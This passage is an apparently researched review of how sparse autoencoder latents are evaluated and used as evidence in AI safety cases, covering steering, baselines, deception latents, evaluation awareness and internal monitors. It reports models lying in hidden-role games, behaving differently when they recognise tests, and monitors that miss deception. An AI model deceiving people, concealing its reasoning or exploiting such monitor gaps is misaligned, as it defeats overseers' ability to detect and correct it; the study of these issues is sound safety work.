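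Among 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both, but they may still affect what the model does, because both scores use the same list of tokens and would miss a latent whose meaning doesn't correspond to particular words.

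Choosing latents by output score also improved steering on *AxBench*, where sparse autoencoders had done poorly. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published scores, but their own dictionaries scored higher than those even without filtering. Compared with these unfiltered dictionaries, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Filtering also drops the concepts whose latents steer badly, which makes it easier to raise the average over the remaining concepts.

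### Do dictionaries with better explanations steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked the same question of whole dictionaries in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 dictionaries on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each one SAEBench's explanation score and a steering score from *AxBench*. For the steering score, a language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that fails completely on one gets 0.

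Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this is the share of dictionary pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. About 65% of pairs were therefore in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. In the conference version (2026), they report that the correlation between explanation and steering scores fell to 0.08 after this selection, which is not clearly different from zero.

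| Dictionaries | Correlation before selection | Correlation after selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| L0 of about 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| L0 of about 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The October version gives −0.07 after selection, but it compares explanation scores with each dictionary's percentage gain in steering. A dictionary that starts with a low steering score can more easily make a large percentage gain, so the −0.07 is harder to interpret.

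Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because after selection the steering score covers only the selected latents, while the explanation score still covers the whole dictionary. The result shows that a dictionary's average explanation score is a poor predictor of how well its best latents steer. Among those latents, the ones with accurate descriptions might still steer better.

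The selected scores also include some luck, because the team tried several groups of latents for each dictionary and kept the group that steered best. This noise would weaken any correlation.

The paper's selection method improved on the output score by 13% to 41%, depending on the model, when calculated directly from the average scores. The paper's higher headline figure of 52.52% is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection.

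### A matching direction on a silent latent

A latent can also have the right direction and never fire. Bal (2026) tested this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a small artificial model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions. The model represents the 22 most important features and drops the other ten. Bal trained two TopK dictionaries on it, a good one with four active latents per input and a weaker one with 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal removed the latent with the most similar direction and measured how far the feature's output fell compared with the other outputs.

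In the weaker dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired in 500 samples containing only their feature, so removing them changed nothing. In the good dictionary, the same was true of two of the 22.

Only one of the 17 failures passed the standard cosine cutoff of 0.90, with a similarity of 0.92, although the paper's abstract describes the 17 as 77% of the features that passed. The others were the best matches available, and most were poor. When Bal repeated the experiment with settings that made the results exactly reproducible, 18 of the weaker dictionary's matches passed the cutoff, and three of those never fired. In the good dictionary, all 22 passed and two never fired.

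The failure rate among good matches was therefore 17% and 9%, not 77%. Even these rates are uncertain, because the share of features that passed the cutoff in the weaker dictionary rose from about 11% in the first experiment to 82% in the second. Bal attributes the changed counts to training that ended at different weights, but the difference is large for two versions of the same setup.

Most failures in the second experiment had a similarity above 0.99. The model had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along a line, and the dictionary had learned one latent for each pair. For example, in the good dictionary, latent 78 fired whenever feature 1 was present and never when feature 8 was present. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the similarity, as MCC does, so latent 78 counted as a nearly perfect match for both features. Keeping the sign would have ruled out every failure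 in the second experiment.

These latents could still steer the model's output. When Bal forced latent 78 to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. The latent therefore gave precise control over feature 8 even though it was useless for detecting it. However, it could never take a negative value on its own. Checking whether the latent fired would have been enough to find the problem without an intervention.

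Bal also tested a public GPT-2 dictionary on 83 concepts, using a lower cutoff of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the matched latents never fired. Seven latents are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models.

### Comparing a latent with random ones

Changing almost any latent affects the output somewhat, so the size of an effect means little without a baseline. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* shows how much a baseline can change the conclusion. It studies a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices suggest. The data cover 45 trading sessions for options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

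The standard method found five families of concepts that were stable across training seeds: moneyness (how an option's strike price compares with the current price), lagged skew, lagged curvature, the current price level and interest rates. Probes on the latents also predicted several of these properties on new data, explaining 27% to 49% of their variance.

The study then used patching, which replaces a latent's value with its value on another input. It compared the effect of patching each concept's latent with a baseline, the effect of patching randomly chosen latents from the same dictionary. For moneyness, the effect was 4.49 times the baseline. For the other four families, the average effect was no larger than the baseline.

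This doesn't show that the network ignores the other four. The random latents belong to a trained dictionary and may also matter to the forecast, so an effect at the baseline is typical of the dictionary's latents rather than zero. A concept spread over several latents would also look weak when patched one latent at a time. Lagged skew combined with moneyness did have a larger effect than random pairs of latents, although the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.03).

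The partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues built provide a similar baseline for editing tests.

### What a failed intervention refutes

Someone who uses a latent only to detect a concept can reasonably reply that it doesn't need to control anything. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real entities and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. One latent was a good detector of invented names in this test, firing on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. It was useless for preventing made-up answers, because amplifying it up to 50 times didn't make the model refuse to answer more often.

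One direction both detected and changed a different behavior, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting. But this direction was built from the output weights of the two competing tokens, so it's unsurprising that adding it changed which token the model chose. A direction derived from activations was nearly at right angles to it.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why a direction that represents a concept may have little effect. They measure the concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. For a small push along direction *v*, the change in this probability is approximately

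$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

Here *Jv* is the push's effect on each token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities, and *r* is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability *p*. The first factor, capacity, is how much the push affects the output overall. The second, responsiveness, is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. The third, alignment, is whether the push favors the concept's tokens over others.

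The same push can have very different effects depending on how probable the concept's tokens already are. Suppose it raises the score of every concept token by a small amount δ and leaves the others unchanged. The concept tokens' total probability *q* then rises by about δ*q*(1 − *q*). This is 0.16δ when *q* is 20% but only 0.001δ when *q* is 0.1%, a 160-fold difference.

In experiments on four language models and 50 concepts, low responsiveness reduced the effect of pushing along a concept's direction by 95%, and low capacity reduced it by 84%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, making the concept less likely. Shafran and Geva used probes and differences between average activations instead of dictionary latents, but the formula applies to any direction.

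A failed intervention is therefore evidence that a latent doesn't control a particular output in the contexts tested. It doesn't refute a claim about what the latent detects, which researchers should test on labeled examples. Successful steering doesn't establish detection either, since the "hair" latent and Bal's latent 78 could steer toward things they didn't detect. The word "detect" may not even suit every latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes some latents as "pointer-like" because they support the same function across uses while the information they carry varies.

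### When other components compensate

Ablation can also understate how much a latent contributes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model increased another layer's effect, which partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same compensation across ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and noisy.

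Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many components described as backups, because they seem to compensate when another component is removed, are counterweights that were already active before the removal. Suppose a component adds 10 units of support for the correct answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4, leaving a net support of 6. Removing the component also removes the neuron's opposition, so support falls by 6 instead of 10. It looks as though a backup switched on and supplied the missing 4 units, but the neuron only stopped subtracting them.

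To distinguish the two explanations, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the main component's signal instead of just removing it. A backup should stay at its usual level until the signal becomes weak enough, while a counterweight should change steadily with the signal. On a task of judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 later neurons and other directions changed roughly in proportion to the signal. Of these, 52 opposed it and 16 reinforced it. This ratio may not hold elsewhere, because they had chosen directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

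The same problem can arise with dictionary latents, although they weren't tested. Removing a latent shows what the model would do without it, which may differ from how much the latent contributes in the intact model.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for hidden compensation by first removing the main components, then finding others whose removal now matters more than before. This could also help when several latents share a concept, since removing one may have little effect while the others remain.

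### When a change takes the model outside its normal range

Steering has the opposite problem: a large enough change can produce an effect that never occurs in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even modest interventions can create activations the model would not produce on its own. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of the point (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, about 1.41*r* from its center. They found similar shifts when they replaced real activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and they note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

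Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the model, but misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the intervention may produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally until an intervention activated the pathways. The researchers could switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

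One method, tested on a task of choosing "he" or "she", searches for the direction whose replacement best changes the model's answer. When it was trained on models with the more easily visible kinds of hidden pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. Staying close to natural activations did not prevent this, since successes that depended on a hidden pathway tended to be closer to their nearest natural activation than other successes on this task.

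The problem seems less common in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen 2.5 7B, about 30% did in one setting, where the team had prevented the search from using the direction the model normally relies on. This check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. The study also didn't test dictionary latents.

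A latent's effect on the output depends most on how strongly it is steered. The "primary" latent affected the output only when the steering was so strong that the model repeated one word. Arad and colleagues' output score, which they use to find latents that steer well, also comes from a very large change, adding ten times the strongest activation of any latent on the prompt. A high score shows that a latent can push the model toward certain words, but the latent may never do so at its normal strength.

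## Would a safety case that relies on features survive a change of metric?

Whether a latent detects a concept, controls it or does both matters most when a company uses latents to argue that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model is very unlikely to sabotage the company's research while it works as a coding agent", and divides it into smaller claims that people can test. One smaller claim might be that the model doesn't deceive its users, and the evidence might be that its deception latents don't activate. Latent A would be poor evidence for that claim, despite its precision of 0.98 and its nearly perfect explanation score, because it doesn't activate on most cases of its concept.

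### Why safety arguments look inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behavior can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't show that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, and concluded that the most demanding ones assume access to evidence from inside the model, while outside evaluators usually see only its outputs.

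They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from the finding to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The argument from inactive deception latents is fragile for the second reason if its only support is a metric that barely penalizes missed cases.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to have access to three kinds of internal evidence: linear probes, activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training. Dictionary latents are not on the list, and the paper cites several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than probes.

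Internal evidence is also becoming more important because written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

### Features in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the tests run on the model and their results. A system card contains many of the claims that a safety case would need, but it is not a complete safety case. Several cards include evidence from features, which here usually means dictionary latents.

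Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments on evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features that seemed to represent that a scenario was artificial were active when researchers tried to trick the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

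Another Anthropic system card describes monitoring feature activations in cases where a model deceived someone by omitting information. For Claude Mythos Preview, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that card, lists feature labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated pipeline that used features for deception, reward hacking and other concepts to monitor sampled transcripts from the model's training.

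The Mythos 5.2 card reports how common evaluation awareness is. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to something the model did. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

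These findings depend on what particular features did in particular transcripts, on a judge's reading of the internal evidence, or on an intervention. None depends on a score for a whole dictionary, such as average F1, absorption or explanation accuracy, so a change in the ranking of dictionary designs would not undermine them. They could still fail if those particular features had low recall or misleading labels.

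Anthropic also bases its overall risk ratings on other evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Four kinds of claim

A safety case can use a latent to support four kinds of claim, and each kind needs a different measurement. The table uses latents A and B from the earlier example, in which 10,000 of the million tokens carry the concept.

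| Claim | Measurement needed | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is present when the latent fires | Precision | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| The concept is absent when the latent is silent | Recall, and whether other latents have absorbed the missing cases | Misses 7,050 of 10,000 | Misses 1,000 of 10,000 |
| A monitor built on the latent works | Precision and recall at the real base rate | 50 false alarms | 11,000 false alarms |
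| Suppressing the latent changes behavior | An intervention | Unknown | Unknown |

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a token carries the concept. If latent A fires, that probability rises to 99.8%, but if A doesn't fire, it falls only to 7.3%. If latent B fires, the probability rises to 90%, and if B doesn't fire, it falls to 1.1%.

A deceptive model would probably deceive more than once, which gives even a poor detector several chances to catch it. If A's misses were independent, it would miss ten cases in a row only about 3% of the time. But misses often follow a pattern. If A never fires on lies of omission, it will miss all of them, however many there are. A claim that deception is absent therefore requires knowing the latent's recall on each important kind of deception, as well as its average recall.

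The 43% figure for evaluation awareness also depends on both kinds of error. If the pipeline flags a share *r* of the transcripts that deserve it and a share *f* of those that don't, and flags a share *o* overall, the true share is

$$\frac{o - f}{r - f}$$

A reported 43% would mean a true share of 47% if *r* were 0.80 and *f* were 0.10, but 20% if *r* were 0.95 and *f* were 0.30. These error rates are invented, but they show why a percentage from an internal monitor should be reported with its error rates. The rise from earlier models is informative only if the error rates stayed about the same.

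A developer can't support all four claims by citing its dictionary's average interpretability score, and even that average depends on how one weights the latents. In their 2025 report on negative results for sparse autoencoders, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the usual explanation score gives a latent that fires constantly no more weight than one that almost never fires. Suppose 64,900 latents score 0.9 and each fires on 0.05% of tokens, while another 100 score 0.6 and each fires on 30%. The plain average is 0.90. But the group of 100 makes up about half of the latents active on an average token, so weighting each latent by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.76. The second figure better describes what a person would see when reading the latents active on a transcript.

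### Monitors when the harm is rare

Most dangers are rarer than the 1% base rate in the example. The next table treats each item as a message instead of a token and assumes that only 100 messages in a million contain the concept, with each latent's error rates unchanged.

| | Alerts | Correct alerts | Missed cases | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000 cases in a million** | | | | |
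| Latent A | 3,000 | 2,950 | 7,050 | 98% |
| Latent B | 20,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 45% |
| **100 cases in a million** | | | | |
| Latent A | about 80 | about 30 | about 70 | 37% |
| Latent B | about 11,200 | 90 | 10 | 0.8% |

At the lower rate, A's precision falls from 0.98 to 0.37 even though the latent hasn't changed. A safety case that quoted 0.98 would imply that 2% of alerts are false, when at this rate 63% are.

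B may still be the better choice if a second check follows it. Suppose a slower, more careful test catches 95% of the real cases that reach it and wrongly passes on 1% of the others. It would reduce B's 11,200 alerts to just under 200, of which about 85 would be correct. A second check can't recover the 70 cases that A misses, because they never reach it. The first stage of a monitor therefore needs high recall, while precision matters more at the last stage.

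Supervised probes can also produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses with a false positive rate of 1%. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, such probes would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

A high AUROC can hide this problem. An AUROC of 0.999 means that, on average, one harmless message in a thousand scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one, which is a thousand in every million harmless messages. To judge whether a monitor is usable, a reader needs the numbers of alerts and misses at the threshold the developer will use.

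### Latents labeled "deception"

*The Secret Agenda*, by DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), contains the most direct test of deception latents. They gave language models the transcript of an invented game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which team they are on. The model is the secret leader of one team, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. The rules forbid lying, but nothing enforces the ban, and the model can probably win only by lying. All 38 models lied at least once.

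The team then looked at latents from Gemma Scope while the model lied. Latents with the automated labels "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the examples. Only one of the expected latents, labeled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. Inferring that the model was honest because the first four were inactive would have been a mistake.

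The labels may still be accurate. A latent that fires on news stories about misinformation is correctly labeled "misinformation in news contexts", and a judge could use that label to predict when the latent fires. But text about deception is different from text in which the speaker is deceiving someone, so a high explanation score for that label would not mean that the latent detects lying.

The model might also represent the exchange as playing a game rather than as deceiving anyone. Anthropic's card on deception by omission describes how the model's internals conflate roleplay with deception, so monitors have difficulty telling the two apart. The one latent that fired, a secrecy latent, might fire just as reliably when the model tells the truth, because everyone in the game is hiding something. We can't judge its precision without comparing against games in which the model tells the truth.

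DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by adjusting more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, the model kept claiming to be a snail even with these features at their lowest setting. Raising the "tactical deception and misdirection methods" feature to its highest setting didn't stop the lies either. Suppressing features about bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the controls worked for at least some topics.

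These results are preliminary, with 2 to 30 games per model, and the team describes larger studies as the next step. The results are stronger evidence against choosing latents by label, which also worked poorly in *AxBench*, than against dictionaries in general.

A second study of a social game, *Among Us* (2025), supports this distinction. It tested 18 models in a game of hidden roles and found two latents that detected deception well, but neither could be used to steer the model to lie less. The two studies differ on whether latents can detect lies, but in both, the latents tried could not prevent them. The detection result from *Among Us* could support a monitor in a safety case, but neither study supports a claim that suppressing deception latents makes a model honest.

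DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with another approach. They gave models 149 prompts about insider trading and, ignoring the latents' labels, compared every latent's average activation between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. But the latents that best separated them had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that places a trade contains a quantity, so these latents may detect the trade itself rather than anything about the model's ethical reasoning, and a plain text filter might separate the responses just as well.

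### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting whether a user intends harm, which developers care about and which has clear right answers. Their harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The training set had 4,046 examples. To test generalization, they used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

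A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. Combining several latents closed most of the gap on familiar data, and about 20 latents fit it almost perfectly. But these combinations did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks.

The team had expected the opposite, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should have had less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They suggest the probe may have failed because harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, because the dictionary did not learn the right concepts cleanly, or because its latents represent misleading patterns just as well as useful ones.

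The dictionary also lacked some of the relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on Gemma Scope's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data. A safety case based only on tests with familiar prompts would have shown almost no loss. Here, changing the test set alters the conclusion more than changing the formula would.

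The text used to train the dictionary also matters. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat conversations closed about half the gap between latents and the linear probe. A safety case that uses a dictionary trained on ordinary web text to monitor a chatbot should therefore show that its latents still work on conversations.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested latent probes where they might be expected to help most, such as when training data is scarce or mislabeled. Latent probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve its performance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe these results as "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post.

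Smith and colleagues cite a contrary result, an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which latents did slightly better than linear probes. The advantage came from taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt before training the classifier, which helps when the evidence is scattered. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an attention probe, which has its own way of combining tokens, could match this. The way a detector combines tokens may therefore explain an advantage that researchers would otherwise attribute to the dictionary.

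Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, objects that most comparisons use clean labels and test data much like the training data, which may understate the value of latents in practice. This is a reasonable criticism of many benchmarks, but it applies less well to these two studies, because Smith and colleagues tested on unfamiliar jailbreaks and Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately included poor data.

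When people can define a danger in advance and label examples of it, the evidence favors a supervised probe over a latent. A developer can still use a latent, but the safety case should include the probe's results on the same data. If the developer reported only that the latent detects harmful requests far better than chance, the claim would be true, but readers would not learn that a better monitor was available.

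### What suppression can and can't support

Claims about suppression depend least on the usual metrics. If suppressing a latent reliably changes what a model does, a low F1 or explanation score doesn't invalidate that result. In an example from Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 multiple-choice questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user intended harm. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss.

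This is good evidence that the feature matters to the wrong answers in this setting. It doesn't show that the feature contributes to every refusal, or that the model will help whenever the feature is inactive. Those claims would need tests of recall on other kinds of requests.

It is harder to draw a conclusion when suppressing features doesn't change a model's behavior than when it does. Suppose researchers suppress evaluation-awareness features and the model behaves as well as before. To conclude that it doesn't behave well merely because it recognizes the test, they need features with high recall. If the features cover only 30% of the cases in which the model recognizes a test, it may still do so in the other 70%.

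The Sonnet 4.5 experiments contain both kinds of result. Misbehavior sometimes rose after suppression, which is evidence that recognizing tests affected the model's behavior. Transformer also reports that the model with suppressed features remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. This is reassuring only to the extent that suppression removed the model's awareness of being tested. The model mentioned being tested less often after suppression, but that is only partial evidence that the awareness was gone, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

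On the Mythos 5.2 card, cheema raises a different objection. Even an accurate finding that 43% of transcripts show awareness affecting some choice doesn't establish whether the model would behave worse without that awareness, or by how much. The awareness might have changed a minor detail or prevented a serious violation. Suppression experiments could measure the difference in behavior if they removed enough of the awareness.

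### Features as leads for other tests

The best defense of using features in safety work is that they only need to point to possible problems, which a different test can then confirm or reject. If nine out of ten of these problems turn out to be false, the tenth may still justify the search. A precision of 0.1 would be acceptable for this purpose, although it would be useless as direct evidence.

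This worked for Smith and colleagues in their own project. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. They then found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, so any classifier could have succeeded by detecting them. They fixed the data before training their final probes. The dictionary therefore contributed to the probes' excellent results, but a direct comparison of scores doesn't show that contribution.

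Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without a dictionary. For example, a researcher can train a linear probe and read the texts it scores highest. This weakens the claim that such discoveries require a dictionary, but a lead is just as useful if another method could also have found it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses ordinary text in place of a dictionary's latents. It trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team then checked the findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and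 varied prompts. Once such checks succeed, a safety case can rest on them and depends much less on the accuracy of the original description.

Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the model's data. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the tools helped, because the teams differed in more than their tools.

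The defense works only for problems that an investigation finds. If a search with features turns up nothing, there is no lead to confirm, and the strength of that result as evidence depends on the search's recall. The confirming test also has to be independent. If a latent's label suggested a problem and a second researcher confirmed it by reading the same latent's strongest examples, both could be misled in the same way.

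Developers increasingly treat interpretability as one tool among several. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific safety problems. Neel Nanda's talk about this change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as a leading example.

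Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A safety case based mainly on the absence of alerts from internal monitors would therefore rely on them more than their developers do.

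### What a case should report

A safety case can make its use of features much easier to check by reporting the kind of evidence each claim needs and enough detail for readers to calculate scores with other metrics.

| Claim | What to report | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Precision on realistic text at the threshold in use | The latent's strongest examples |
| Absent | Recall on cases collected without using the latent, separately for each important kind | A balanced explanation score |
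| Monitor works | Expected alerts and misses over a range of base rates, with the same figures for a supervised probe | AUROC alone |
| Suppression changes behavior | The effect compared with equally strong changes to unrelated latents, and how much of the concept remains | A correlation between the latent and the behavior |

The most useful thing a safety case can report is the full count of hits, false alarms, misses and correct silences. A reader can use these four numbers to work out precision, recall, F1 or any weighted version of it, and to adjust precision for a different base rate. F1 alone isn't enough for this. The developer should also state how it chose the latent and the threshold, and take the four counts from examples it didn't use for either choice.

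Using a latent's silence as evidence that a danger is absent requires testing the latent on many examples of that danger. If it fires on all 30 test examples, its miss rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 examples without a miss. For strategic deception, most of these examples would have to come from staged scenarios, and the safety case should explain why success on them is likely to carry over to real use.

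These figures also go out of date. The dictionary for Mythos Preview came from a snapshot taken late in training, and further training can change the activations that a latent responds to. A developer who updates the model but keeps the dictionary should repeat the tests, especially the recall tests, because a latent that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to detect.

Setting the requirements before choosing a metric makes a claim less likely to depend on that choice. Suppose a monitor may miss at most 20% of cases and raise at most 15,000 alerts per million messages. At a base rate of 1%, latent A has the higher precision and latent B the higher F1, but neither qualifies, because A misses 70% of cases and B raises 20,000 alerts. If the developer ignores the weaker half of B's firings, B raises 10,000 alerts, 8,000 of them correct. It then misses exactly 20% of cases and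 meets both requirements.

If only 100 messages in a million are harmful, the adjusted latent still meets both requirements, with about 2,100 alerts and 20 missed cases, but only 4% of its alerts are now correct. The developer could still claim that the monitor meets its limits on misses and workload, but not that most of its alerts are correct.
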